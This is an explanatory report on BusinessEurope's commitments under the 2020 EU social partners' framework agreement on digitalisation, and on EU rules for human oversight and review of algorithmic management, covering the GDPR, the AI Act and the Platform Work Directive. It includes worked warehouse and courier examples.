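# BusinessEurope, the 2020 Framework Agreement on Digitalisation and Rules for AI at Work

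## BusinessEurope and what the 2020 agreement commits it to

BusinessEurope is the main confederation of private employers at EU level. Its members are national business federations from 36 countries, such as Lewiatan in Poland, CIP in Portugal and the Malta Chamber. It lobbies the EU institutions on their behalf. It is also one of the European social partners, the employer organisations and trade unions that the EU consults on social policy and that may negotiate agreements with each other. In that role, it signed the European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation (the 2020 agreement) on 22 June 2020. The agreement covers training, working time, AI and surveillance at work, and says that humans should keep control over machines and AI in the workplace.

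Much of the later argument concerns algorithmic management, which is the use of software, with or without AI, to assign, schedule, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, or to help managers do so. Examples include an app that offers a courier the next delivery and a program that draws up a supermarket's shift rota or ranks warehouse staff by speed. The 2020 agreement does not use the term, but its passages on AI in recruitment, evaluation and dismissal cover much of the same subject. BusinessEurope has since opposed new binding EU rules on algorithmic management, including in the European Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act. How consistent this is with signing the agreement depends on what BusinessEurope committed to, which was less than the agreement's wording suggests.

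The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) signed for workers, together with the liaison committee of EUROCADRES and CEC, which represents professional and managerial staff. BusinessEurope signed for employers, along with SMEunited, which represents crafts and small and medium-sized firms, and CEEP (now SGI Europe), which represents employers that provide public services.

### Two routes under the Treaty

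Under Article 154 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission must consult the social partners twice before it proposes a law on social policy. It first asks them what direction EU action might take. If it still wants to act, it then asks about the content of its planned proposal. The social partners can respond with an opinion or tell the Commission that they want to negotiate an agreement themselves. They then have nine months to do so, unless they and the Commission agree to extend this. They can also negotiate on subjects the Commission has not raised.

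Article 155 provides two ways for an agreement to take effect. In one, the signatories jointly ask for a decision by the Council, where national ministers sit. In practice the Council adopts a directive, which every member state has to write into its own law. This works only for subjects on which the Treaty allows EU social legislation, and only if the Commission agrees to propose it. The European University Institute's *ShaPE Final report* notes that parental leave became EU law this way, while other agreements stalled. The Commission refused to put forward a health and safety agreement for hairdressers. When the European Federation of Public Service Unions sued over a similar refusal, the EU's General Court ruled against it in October 2019, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2021.

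The 2020 agreement is an autonomous framework agreement, which means that the signatories' national members implement it through the procedures employers and unions normally use in their country, without EU legislation to give it legal force. The labour lawyer Senatori (2020), in *The European Framework Agreement on Digitalisation*, classes it as "self-initiated and self-implemented". The idea came from the social partners' own work programme for 2019–2021, not from a Commission consultation, and the text needs no act of the Council. Senatori thinks a directive was hardly conceivable because the content is mostly procedure.

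A worker cannot go to court on the basis of the 2020 agreement alone. Battista (2024) notes in *The European Framework Agreement on Digitalisation* that ETUC's guide to the text describes implementation as binding on the signatories' member organisations. That duty falls on federations and unions, not on individual companies, and requires them to promote and implement "tools and measures, where necessary". An employee gets an enforceable right only from a national law, collective agreement or company agreement that implements the text.

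How binding the agreement can become depends on the country. In the signatories' third yearly table of national accounts, ETUC, BusinessEurope, SMEunited and SGI Europe's *Implementation of the ETUC/BusinessEurope/SMEunited/SGI Europe Framework agreement on Digitalisation* (2023), the Estonian partners explain that their law lets them extend agreements to all employees only on pay, working time and rest time. Agreements on anything else bind only the members of the organisations that signed them. The Greek national partners annexed the 2020 agreement to their general collective agreement for 2021 and made it an integral part of that document. This is about as close to legal force as the text has come, although it consists largely of suggestions.

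### Commitments and "measures to be considered"

The negotiations followed a joint fact-finding seminar in February 2019 and ran from June 2019 to March 2020, according to ETUC's *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022). They ended just as the pandemic was sending much of Europe's office staff home.

The European social partners' (2020) agreement applies to all workers and employers in the public and private sectors across the EU and the European Economic Area. It covers work through online platforms only "where an employment relationship exists, as defined nationally", so it excludes couriers whom national law treats as self-employed. Senatori found this choice hard to explain because recent EU labour legislation also takes account of the Court of Justice's more flexible notion of a worker.

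The agreement centres on a five-stage process that management and workers' representatives are to go through together when an enterprise introduces digital tools. First, they explore the subject and build enough trust to discuss it openly. Second, they map the benefits and risks, for which small firms may need outside advice. Third, they agree on a digital strategy with goals for the enterprise. Fourth, they adopt measures, with pilots, priorities, a timetable, resources and a division of roles. Fifth, they assess whether the measures worked and, if necessary, begin again, which is why the signatories call the process circular. At each stage they have to discuss skills, terms of employment, health and safety, relations at work and work organisation.

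The text has no provision for the two sides failing to agree on a strategy in the third stage. Nothing in it stops the employer from going ahead in that case, and the signatories expressly preserved "employers' prerogatives in terms of work organisation". The firmest wording in this part is the promise that workers' representatives "will be provided with such facilities and information as necessary" to participate.

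The agreement then devotes a chapter to each of four topics. Every chapter opens with shared aims and ends with a list introduced by the words "Measures to be considered include". The difference between the aims and the measures matters a good deal for judging what BusinessEurope has promised.

| Topic | Stated in the body of the chapter | Listed as a measure to be considered |
|---|---|---|
| Digital skills and securing employment | Employers commit to introducing technology in a way that benefits employment, productivity and working conditions | The employer pays for job-related training that it requests, in working hours where possible |
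| Connecting and disconnecting | The employer has a duty to ensure safety and health in every aspect of work | Workers need not be contactable out of hours, and extra time worked brings compensation |
| AI and the human in control principle | Human control over machines and AI should be guaranteed | Risk assessment, transparency and effective oversight |
| Human dignity and surveillance | Employers need to respect the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR | Data collection always has a concrete purpose, and workers can contest AI-supported personnel decisions |

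Most of what a worker would want to invoke is in the right-hand column. Some of it is worded as a right, such as "the worker is not obliged to be contactable", but the heading above makes it optional. Quoting such a bullet point without the heading makes the agreement sound stronger than it is. The left-hand column contains broader aims, along with duties that employers already had under health and safety law and the GDPR.

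### A process with little substance?

The labour lawyer Senatori described the agreement's measures as merely optional and illustrative, and pointed out that the signatories had not ranked them. He thought rules on technology at work should deal with power, above all the risk that digital tools shift it away from workers, and he found the loose wording disappointing by that standard. He compared the chapter on disconnecting with a draft directive then before the European Parliament. The draft would have given workers a right not to do any work-related activity by digital means outside working time, whereas the agreement deals only with whether the employer may contact them.

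Mangan (2021), in *Agreement to Discuss*, was more sceptical still. He argued that the text offers "only a process for dialogue" and never defines digitalisation. He could not work out what the third stage was supposed to produce. He compared the agreement with the European social partners' 2002 telework agreement, which defined telework, made it voluntary, and required teleworkers' workload and performance standards to be equivalent to those of comparable staff on the premises. Mangan expected the 2020 agreement to be cited often in policy papers but seldom used in workplaces.

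The signatories wrote in the opening lines of the agreement that member states differ in their economies, labour markets, industrial relations and existing collective agreements, and that employers and workers "know best the situation on the ground". Dutch employers and unions made the same argument in 2023, writing that digitalisation is largely a matter of customisation and that most agreements on it belong at local level.

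This argument has some merit. A rule on training funds that suits Denmark, where employers and unions have run adult education with the state for decades, would mean little in a country with few collective agreements. Senatori himself accepts that solutions have to vary with the size of the firm, the sector and the job. But national differences do not explain why the text lacks a definition. The social partners faced much the same variety of systems in 2002 and still wrote a precise agreement on telework, though telework was a narrower subject. Mangan suggests that the wording is also open because the Commission refused to turn the hairdressers' and public service agreements into law. After that, negotiators had less reason to draft text that could serve as a directive.

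Senatori is more favourable about timing. Companies usually involve workers only once staff have to use a system, after management has made the important decisions. A process that involves workers' representatives at the design stage would change that, if employers followed it. He adds that EU directives on information and consultation already oblige companies above a certain size to consult on decisions likely to change work organisation substantially. Those directives are more useful to workers' representatives facing a reluctant employer because they are law.

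### Three years of implementation

The follow-up clauses are more specific than the rest of the text. National members had three years, until June 2023, to implement the agreement. In each of those years, the Social Dialogue Committee, a joint body of the signatories, was to adopt a table showing what the members had done, and in the fourth year it was to adopt a full report. If a country had not reported or implemented anything after four years, the European organisations would, with the committee's support, take joint action with its national partners to find a way forward. After five years, any signatory can ask for an evaluation and review.

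Battista reviewed the tables for 2021 and 2022 and found nothing in either from France, Italy, Slovenia, Slovakia or Lithuania. Germany and Sweden had contributed only to the 2021 table. He said the absence of countries with such long traditions of industrial relations was probably the agreement's first failure.

The third joint table has 31 country headings, ten with no text under them: France, Iceland, Lithuania, Norway, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The text under "Croatia" describes what Czech employers and unions did. The other 20 countries, all among the EU's 27 members, have their own reports. In four of them (Greece, Hungary, Italy and Portugal), the employers reported without the unions.

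A country with a blank entry may still have acted. Spain's government, for instance, had a plan to train at least 125,000 workers in digital skills, with a role for employers and unions, which Battista counts among the relevant measures. A filled entry can also record very little. Two Portuguese employer federations had sent the text to their members again and done nothing new. Danish organisations were still having it translated, and Polish organisations reported "not much progress". In Luxembourg, the unions had written to the employers' federation in April 2021 to propose talks, which had still not begun two years later. The same Luxembourg organisations had signed a telework agreement in October 2020, which the government then made binding on every employer in the country, so they already had a way to put an agreement into effect.

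Battista sorts the measures from the first two years into four kinds: joint work by national employers and unions, schemes that include the government, initiatives by a single organisation, and cross-border projects. Most concern digital skills, as do most in the 2023 table. Bulgarian partners drew up skills profiles for key occupations across more than a dozen sectors, and Finland counted 39 industry-level development projects under a national working-life programme.

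It is hard to say how much of this the agreement caused. According to Germany's entry, which cites collective agreements from 2015, 2016 and 2018, work on the subject had begun there years before. Austria's €150 million digitisation fund dates from 2018. In Belgium, 29 sectors and subsectors and 340 companies had filed collective agreements on the right to disconnect, but by then Belgian law required sectors to make such arrangements, or companies with at least 20 employees if their sector had not. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, describes the agreement's influence modestly, as inspiration for national organisations.

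AI gets the least attention, and no entry in the 2023 table describes a collective agreement written specifically for AI or algorithmic management. The entries include seminars, handbooks and a survey, and Belgium's National Labour Council promised to start reflecting on algorithms soon. In Poland, all the unions backed a bill that would make employers tell them how workplace algorithms function, but the employers were "definitely sceptical". Hungary's employers, by contrast, wrote that supervision and transparency of AI in their country were still too low and that more regulation was justified, though practice would have to mature first.

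More recent evidence comes from a project covering seven countries, run by Bulgarian trade unionists with employers among the partners. *Social Partners Together Towards a Better and Effective Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Atansova, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the countries have begun to change their labour laws or negotiate agreements on automated monitoring and evaluation, while others lag behind. Workers often have little say before employers introduce a system. The project also aimed to support an EU directive on algorithmic management, so the report is not neutral on policy.

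The full report was due in 2024. The signatories held a closing conference in Brussels that May, and they say on their joint website that the report will appear there "upon adoption". They do not appear to have published it. Without it, there is no agreed list of the countries that failed to act, so there is no obvious starting point for the joint action that the agreement sets out for them. Any signatory has been able to request a review since 22 June 2025, but none, including BusinessEurope, appears to have done so publicly.

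## The "human in control" principle and the legal duties that resemble it

The 2020 agreement's "human in control" principle overlaps with EU rules on human oversight and human review, but it creates neither the duty of oversight nor the right to review. Human oversight is a duty to have people supervise how an automated system works and what effects it has. Human review is a person's right to have a human explain and reconsider a particular automated decision.

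### Control without a definition

The principle appears twice in the agreement's chapter on AI. The European social partners first wrote that the "control of humans over machines and artificial intelligence should be guaranteed" at work and should underpin the use of robotics and AI. They then listed following the principle when deploying AI systems as the first of the "measures to be considered", without adding detail.

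Neither passage defines control. Much of the chapter borrows from ethics guidelines that an expert group advising the Commission published in April 2019. The guidelines described three levels of human involvement, in which a person intervenes in every decision, monitors the system while it runs, or decides whether and how to use it. The signatories closely copied the guidelines' account of trustworthy AI but left out these levels. A company where a manager checks each dismissal and one whose board merely approved the software could both claim that humans are in control.

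The signatories also did not specify who must exercise control, when that person acts, or whether they can overrule the system. The principle does little to protect workers from managers, because it concerns people's control over machines, and an employer who uses software to watch staff more closely still controls the software.

Alongside the principle, the agreement lists three components of trustworthy AI that "must be respected" at work. AI should be lawful, which includes being fair, transparent, safe and free from discrimination. It should follow agreed ethical standards. It should also be technically and socially robust, because well-meant systems can still do harm. The signatories accepted that human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability can conflict, and wrote that employers and workers should address this, but did not explain how.

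The optional measures are more practical. They include checks for erroneous output and a risk assessment that covers physical integrity, psychological safety, confirmation bias and cognitive fatigue. Workers should be free from unfair bias, and AI should be explicable to a degree that depends on the context, severity and consequences. A system that decides who gets work would presumably need a fuller explanation than one that plans a forklift's route, but the agreement does not specify who decides how much explanation is enough.

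### Requests for human intervention

The clause most useful to an individual worker is in the chapter on dignity and surveillance. It covers AI in "human-resource procedures", such as recruitment, evaluation, promotion, dismissal and performance analysis. The employer should provide information about the system. An affected worker can request human intervention, contest the decision, or both, "along with testing of the AI outcomes".

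This clause comes much closer to human review than the principle does. It applies wherever an employer uses AI in such a procedure, even if a manager takes the final decision. But it is another measure to be considered, sets no deadline and does not oblige the employer to answer. Senatori points out that the signatories also did not settle whether a worker who successfully contests a decision can have it reversed. The European Parliament's employment committee had been clearer in 2020, recommending that workers learn how to request a human review "in order to have an automated decision reversed".

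ETUC's guide for its member unions gives the AI provisions a stronger reading. It uses "must" where the signed text says that AI "should" be lawful, ethical and robust. Under fairness, it adds "the right to have a human make a decision", which is not in the agreement. The guide also puts the clause on personnel decisions in the AI chapter, where it looks like an application of the human in control principle. But on the principle itself, ETUC only repeats that the passage is meant to secure human control, so even the union reading offers no test of whether an employer has complied.

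BusinessEurope does not appear to have published a clause-by-clause reading of the agreement. The nearest evidence of its view is ETUC's remark that the five-stage partnership process was the employers' key priority in the negotiations, while the unions cared more about the issues it would cover. An employer could reasonably infer from this and the clause on employers' prerogatives that management decides where a human steps in, and that a worker can request intervention afterwards.

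The two readings therefore differ on whether a person has to make the decision in the first place. The signed text is closer to the employer's side, since it lets workers ask for intervention but gives them no right to a human decision-maker. Nobody can settle the matter authoritatively, because the signatories may answer member organisations' questions about the agreement separately.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

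Article 22 of the GDPR is binding and has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies whether or not the software counts as AI.

An employer can automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees can seldom refuse freely. For decisions that rest on a contract or consent, the employer has to let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. The agreement's clause on personnel decisions uses similar wording.

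The contract exception matters most for employees because they all have a contract. Senatori reports that labour lawyers favour a strict interpretation, under which automation is not "necessary" if the employer could achieve the same goal less intrusively. They still see a risk that the exception will weaken workers' rights and want additional rules specific to employment. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording the exception to apply even where a human could have taken the decision, which would undercut the strict interpretation.

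Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a manager really does consider the case, the article no longer applies, and the employee cannot use it to contest the decision, however bad the manager's judgement was. The agreement's clause is not limited to solely automated decisions.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists tools for managing workers as high-risk. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, which at work is normally the employer.

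Article 14 mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, detect malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that they must also be able to stop the system or override its decision.

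Article 26 sets out the employer's duties as a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives. This requires less than the joint process in the 2020 agreement, but an authority can enforce it.

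These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for high-risk workplace systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the amendments article by article, shows no change to the wording of Articles 14 or 26.

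The transitional rule may matter more to workers than the delay. If a system was on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to private employers using it only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private employer could therefore use an older scoring tool for years without having to appoint an overseer under Article 26.

Companies also lack most of the technical standards that would show them how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

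### A productivity score in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse company uses AI to score its staff on productivity and propose fewer shifts for those with low scores. A manager approves the cut for one employee, along with those for 200 others, in less than a minute, which leaves under a third of a second per person.

| Text | What the employer must do | What the employee can ask for |
|---|---|---|
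| 2020 agreement | Nothing enforceable, unless a national law, collective agreement or company agreement implements the text | Human intervention or a challenge to the decision, if the local rules provide for it |
| Article 22 GDPR | Avoid deciding by software alone, unless an exception applies | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and a challenge to the decision, where the employer relies on a contract or consent |
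| Articles 14 and 26 AI Act | From 2 December 2027, for new or significantly redesigned systems: appoint capable overseers, monitor the system, keep logs and inform staff | Nothing under these two articles, though Article 86 gives a right to an explanation |

Under the 2020 agreement, the company could point to the manager as the human in control, and the union could reply that a manager who hasn't read the list isn't in control of it. The principle is too vague to settle the dispute, so the union would do better to rely on the measures that accompany it. A risk assessment that properly covered confirmation bias and cognitive fatigue would have to address bulk approval, and the loss of pay is a good reason for a fuller explanation. The union can rely on these measures only if the company has agreed to apply them.

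Article 22 is the employee's best option today. The company would argue that the decision was not solely automated because a manager approved it. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 make that argument hard to sustain, because they require human involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about Uber drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal likewise did not accept largely symbolic human involvement as a real decision.

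In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The warehouse case differs in that the employer may produce the score itself, but the court's reasoning fits a manager who accepts every score without reading it.

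The employee would also have to show that the effect was significant. Losing one shift in a year might not qualify, while losing a fifth of her income very probably would. If she succeeds on both points, the company would need one of the exceptions. It would struggle to show that automation was necessary, because it already employs a manager who could have reviewed the cases.

The outcome under the AI Act is less certain, even after December 2027. The score would count as high-risk. Providers can sometimes argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but not when it profiles people. Evaluating an individual's performance at work is profiling. The provider would therefore have to enable the manager to understand and override the scores, and the employer would have to give the manager enough training, authority and support to do so.

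But Articles 14 and 26 don't require a separate check of each employee's case or set a minimum time for one. The legislators wrote a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other systems, Article 26 lets employers organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. An authority could still find that a manager with 201 cases and a few seconds lacked the "necessary support". That seems the better reading, though no court has yet had to rule on it.

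*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for relying mainly on providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, although design and working context also cause it. A warning on the screen will not help much if the employer expects the manager to clear the list before the next shift starts.

The employee's rights under the Act are limited. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended law, lists the right to complain to the market surveillance authority and the right to an explanation of individual decisions. Fines for breaching most operator duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but neither the fines nor these rights oblige the company to give the shifts back.

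For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres and interviewed union representatives at eight of them. Workers felt less negative about AI scoring where they could challenge it more easily and a manager could correct mistakes. Many managers, however, seemed to have a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked. The findings are about how fair the process feels and do not show whether the corrected scores were more accurate.

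### If the software is a fixed formula

If the score is simply items picked per hour, adjusted by weights that a manager typed into a spreadsheet, the AI Act would very probably not apply. Its definition of an AI system requires the software to infer how to produce its output, and its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. Software that doesn't use machine learning can still count as AI, because the Digital Omnibus lists expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation among the types of AI. An elaborate rota optimiser might therefore qualify.

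This version of the case may be more typical. An OECD survey of 6,047 firms in six countries found that most of the software firms use to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers is not AI (Stan 2026, *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*).

Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, since a spreadsheet can process personal data automatically and the manager's approval would be no more meaningful than before. The 2020 agreement would lose most of its relevance. Its general principle, the vaguest part of the agreement, refers to "machines" as well as AI, so it arguably still covers the formula. But the clause on human intervention, which told the employee what to ask for, is limited to AI systems. If she worked through a digital labour platform, Articles 10 and 11 of the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive would provide for both oversight and review, whether or not the software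 was AI.

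## BusinessEurope and the Platform Work Directive

The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive on 9 December 2021, about eighteen months after BusinessEurope signed the 2020 agreement. The directive covers employment status and algorithmic management. Employment status refers to whether a courier is an employee, with a minimum wage and sick pay, or self-employed. Most of the rules on algorithmic management would still apply to a platform that proved all its couriers were self-employed.

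Until the EU adopted the directive in 2024, BusinessEurope argued mostly about employment status. The changes it has asked for in 2026 concern algorithmic management.

### The dispute over employment status

About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of them as self-employed, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The Commission proposed a presumption of employment, under which a platform worker would count as an employee if there was evidence of at least two of five signs of control, unless the platform proved otherwise. The signs included capping pay, supervising the work and restricting the freedom to refuse tasks.

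BusinessEurope's *EU Commission proposal ignores the diversity of platform work* (2021), a statement issued the same day, is entirely about this rule. Director General Markus Beyrer accused the Commission of making a political statement, and BusinessEurope argued that many platform workers choose to be self-employed. If the Commission's estimate is right, most platform workers are not misclassified, so BusinessEurope had some reason to worry that genuine freelancers might also meet the test. Agence Europe's *Platforms directive welcomed, except by employers* reported that ETUC welcomed the proposal but feared that the criteria could end up legitimising the subordination of self-employed workers.

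In a position paper of 20 June 2022, BusinessEurope (2022) supported the "key aim" of improving working conditions in platform work, where there were problems, and accepted that platforms must not misclassify workers. It still called the Commission's approach wrong. It wanted any EU criteria to serve only as guidance for national governments, and it wanted to drop the presumption of employment but keep the reversed burden of proof, so that a platform would still have to prove its case in a dispute. If the presumption stayed, BusinessEurope wanted it to require three criteria and not to apply while a platform was contesting it. It warned that platforms could otherwise owe social contributions for years before a court decided.

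The paper also cites a Copenhagen Economics study for the industry group Delivery Platforms Europe. The study found that 250,000 couriers could leave delivery work if an EU-wide shift removed flexible work. The presumption would not have required such a shift, since employees can have flexible hours too.

### BusinessEurope on algorithms, 2022–2023

Only the last three of the June 2022 paper's 36 numbered paragraphs deal with algorithmic management. In them, BusinessEurope supported the aim of giving platform workers tailored rights to transparency about automated monitoring and decisions. It then made three objections:

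- Existing law, above all Article 22 of the GDPR, already dealt with most of the issues, and the proposal might stop platforms from relying on consent or legitimate interest to process workers' data.
- Regular risk and impact assessments, written reasons at short notice, extra trained staff for human oversight and experts for consulting workers would be excessive burdens and "should therefore be simplified".
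- Platforms should not have to reveal trade secrets or full algorithms, only data relevant to working conditions.

The objection about existing law is only partly right. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas the proposal covered systems that "take or support" decisions, as quoted by the trade union confederation CESI. According to EESC's *Disentangling the regulatory jungle*, employers in the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, went further and claimed that the GDPR and the forthcoming AI Act already met the requirements for human oversight. The AI Act was only a draft at the time, and its duties for high-risk workplace systems still do not apply.

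BusinessEurope (2022) also tried to narrow the rules in a letter of 24 October 2022 to the chair of the European Parliament's employment committee. It asked for the directive to cover only automated decisions, "as initially proposed by the European Commission", and to leave out semi-automated ones. This misdescribed the proposal, which had no such limit. The request also went further than anything in the June paper's section on algorithms. Under that limit, a platform could have avoided the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended.

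By December 2023, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states had reached a provisional deal. BusinessEurope's *Platform Work Directive* (2023), a message sent two days before governments were to consider the deal, lists "presumption of employment and additional regulatory burdens" as industry's remaining concerns. Most of the message is about the presumption. The burdens are much the same as in June 2022 and include "additional trained staff to oversee algorithmic management systems".

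### What the EU adopted

Governments did not approve the December deal. The Parliament voted for a revised text on 24 April 2024 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), and the directive became law that autumn.

| Subject | What BusinessEurope wanted | What the directive contains |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of employment | No presumption, but the burden of proof on the platform | A presumption that the platform can rebut |
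| Criteria for employment | Non-binding EU guidance | No EU list: national law decides which facts show direction and control, with consideration to the Court of Justice's case law |
| Presumption during a challenge | Suspension | No provision for suspension |
| Semi-automated decisions | Outside the rules | Inside the rules |
| Oversight staff, assessments, written reasons and experts | Simpler duties | Duties on all four |
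| Trade secrets | No disclosure of full algorithms | Disclosure of the main parameters and their relative importance; courts can order confidential evidence |
| Collective agreements | Priority over binding EU criteria | Freedom to depart from some rules, such as those on consultation, but not from Articles 10 and 11 |

BusinessEurope opposed the presumption of employment, but the outcome on employment status was better for it than that opposition suggests. The final directive dropped the EU-wide criteria, which ETUC had also been concerned about. The presumption does not apply in tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless a member state chooses to extend it, so platforms have less reason to fear having to pay years of social security contributions. BusinessEurope did not get most of what it had asked for on algorithmic management.

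### The rules on algorithmic management

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) begins its chapter on algorithms with limits on data. Under Article 7, platforms may not use automated systems to process data on a person's emotional or psychological state or on private conversations. They may not collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. They may not predict whether someone will join a union or strike, or infer traits such as ethnicity, health or political opinions. Article 7 makes no exception for consent.

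Article 9 requires platforms to explain their systems in writing, in plain language, by the first working day. A courier should learn which data and behaviour affect decisions, how much weight the main factors have, and on what grounds the platform can suspend an account or refuse payment. Workers' representatives get a fuller account before the platform introduces a system or makes changes that affect working conditions.

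Article 10, on human oversight, requires platforms to evaluate at least every two years how individual decisions taken or supported by their systems affect people, and to involve workers' representatives. The platform must have enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and it may not punish them for doing so. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must prevent it from recurring, if necessary by changing or abandoning the system. Under Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm.

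Article 11 covers human review. People can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person with the authority to deal with it. For suspensions, refused payments and other serious decisions, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the person requests a review, the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks.

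Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of these articles. They can fine platforms up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### A courier's suspension

Suppose a food delivery platform operates in a country that has already written the directive into national law. Its software flags a self-employed courier suspected of lending her account to someone else, because a faulty GPS signal placed her phone at two restaurants four kilometres apart within a minute. The software recommends suspension.

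An employee, not the software, has to decide whether to lock the account. Article 10(5) also covers restrictions, so the platform cannot automatically lock the account overnight and review the case in the morning. Employers have a reasonable complaint here, because a platform would want to block a stolen account immediately and the article has no exception for emergencies.

The employee agrees with the software and suspends her on Monday 1 March. The platform must give her written reasons that day. Without them, she might never learn that the problem was her location data. She speaks to the contact person, gathers her delivery records and requests a review on 8 March. The platform must reply in writing by 22 March.

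If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it without delay and within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". Read literally, that wording starts the two weeks at the original suspension, so the platform would have to correct the mistake by 15 March, a week before its deadline for answering her. If it cannot correct the decision, it owes her adequate compensation.

She would have had less protection under the other texts. The 2020 agreement does not apply to her because she is self-employed. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the platform could argue that the article does not apply because the employee approved the decision. The platform could not make that argument under Article 11 of the directive, which also covers decisions that software only supports. BusinessEurope wanted to leave those decisions out in October 2022.

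The protection still has gaps. The directive does not specify how long the employee must spend on the case or require a different person to carry out the review. Nor does it require the platform to restore the account in the meantime, so she could lose three weeks' income. Article 11 also excludes "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, who may include some self-employed people. That regulation has its own rules on reasons and complaints.

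Mistaken suspensions seem common enough for review to matter. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers. But American workers' own reports are only a rough guide to Europe. Simet and Bacciarelli also report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The fine came before member states had to apply the directive, which supports BusinessEurope's point that existing law already covers some of these cases.

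### Four countries by the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four missed it. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

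The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Until they do, couriers in those countries cannot normally rely on the directive in a case against a private platform, but they can still use the GDPR.

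### The request to simplify Articles 10 and 11

BusinessEurope asked for changes to the directive before governments had applied it. In January 2025, three months after the directive's adoption, the organisation included it in proposals to cut the burden of 68 EU laws, according to Agence Europe's *BusinessEurope puts forward proposals to reduce bureaucratic burden of 68 legislative texts*.

BusinessEurope (2026) made a more specific request on 27 January 2026, in its response to the Commission's consultation on the Quality Jobs Act. It asked the Commission to simplify Articles 10 and 11 of the directive to reduce platforms' administrative work. It also argued that the directive should not be a model for rules at other workplaces. The annex that contains the request does not propose new wording for either article or estimate their cost.

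The request does not fit the complaint very well. BusinessEurope objected to duties on transparency, risk evaluation, information and consultation. Evaluation is part of Article 10, but most of the duties to inform and consult are in other articles. BusinessEurope was much more precise elsewhere in the annex. For example, it wanted to exempt companies with fewer than 250 workers from reporting on pay gaps, and it put the cost of recording working time in Denmark at about €389 million a year.

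On 18 February, BusinessEurope sent the Commission 27 pages of proposed amendments to the Platform Work Directive and four other pieces of legislation. Agence Europe's *BusinessEurope calls on EU co-legislators to freeze transposition of Pay Transparency Directive* reports that BusinessEurope wants to merge "automated monitoring system" and "automated decision-making system" into a single definition of "algorithmic management systems", and to remove inconsistencies between the directive's limits on personal data and other EU law. Agence Europe mentions no amendment to Articles 10 or 11.

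### Human control and paperwork

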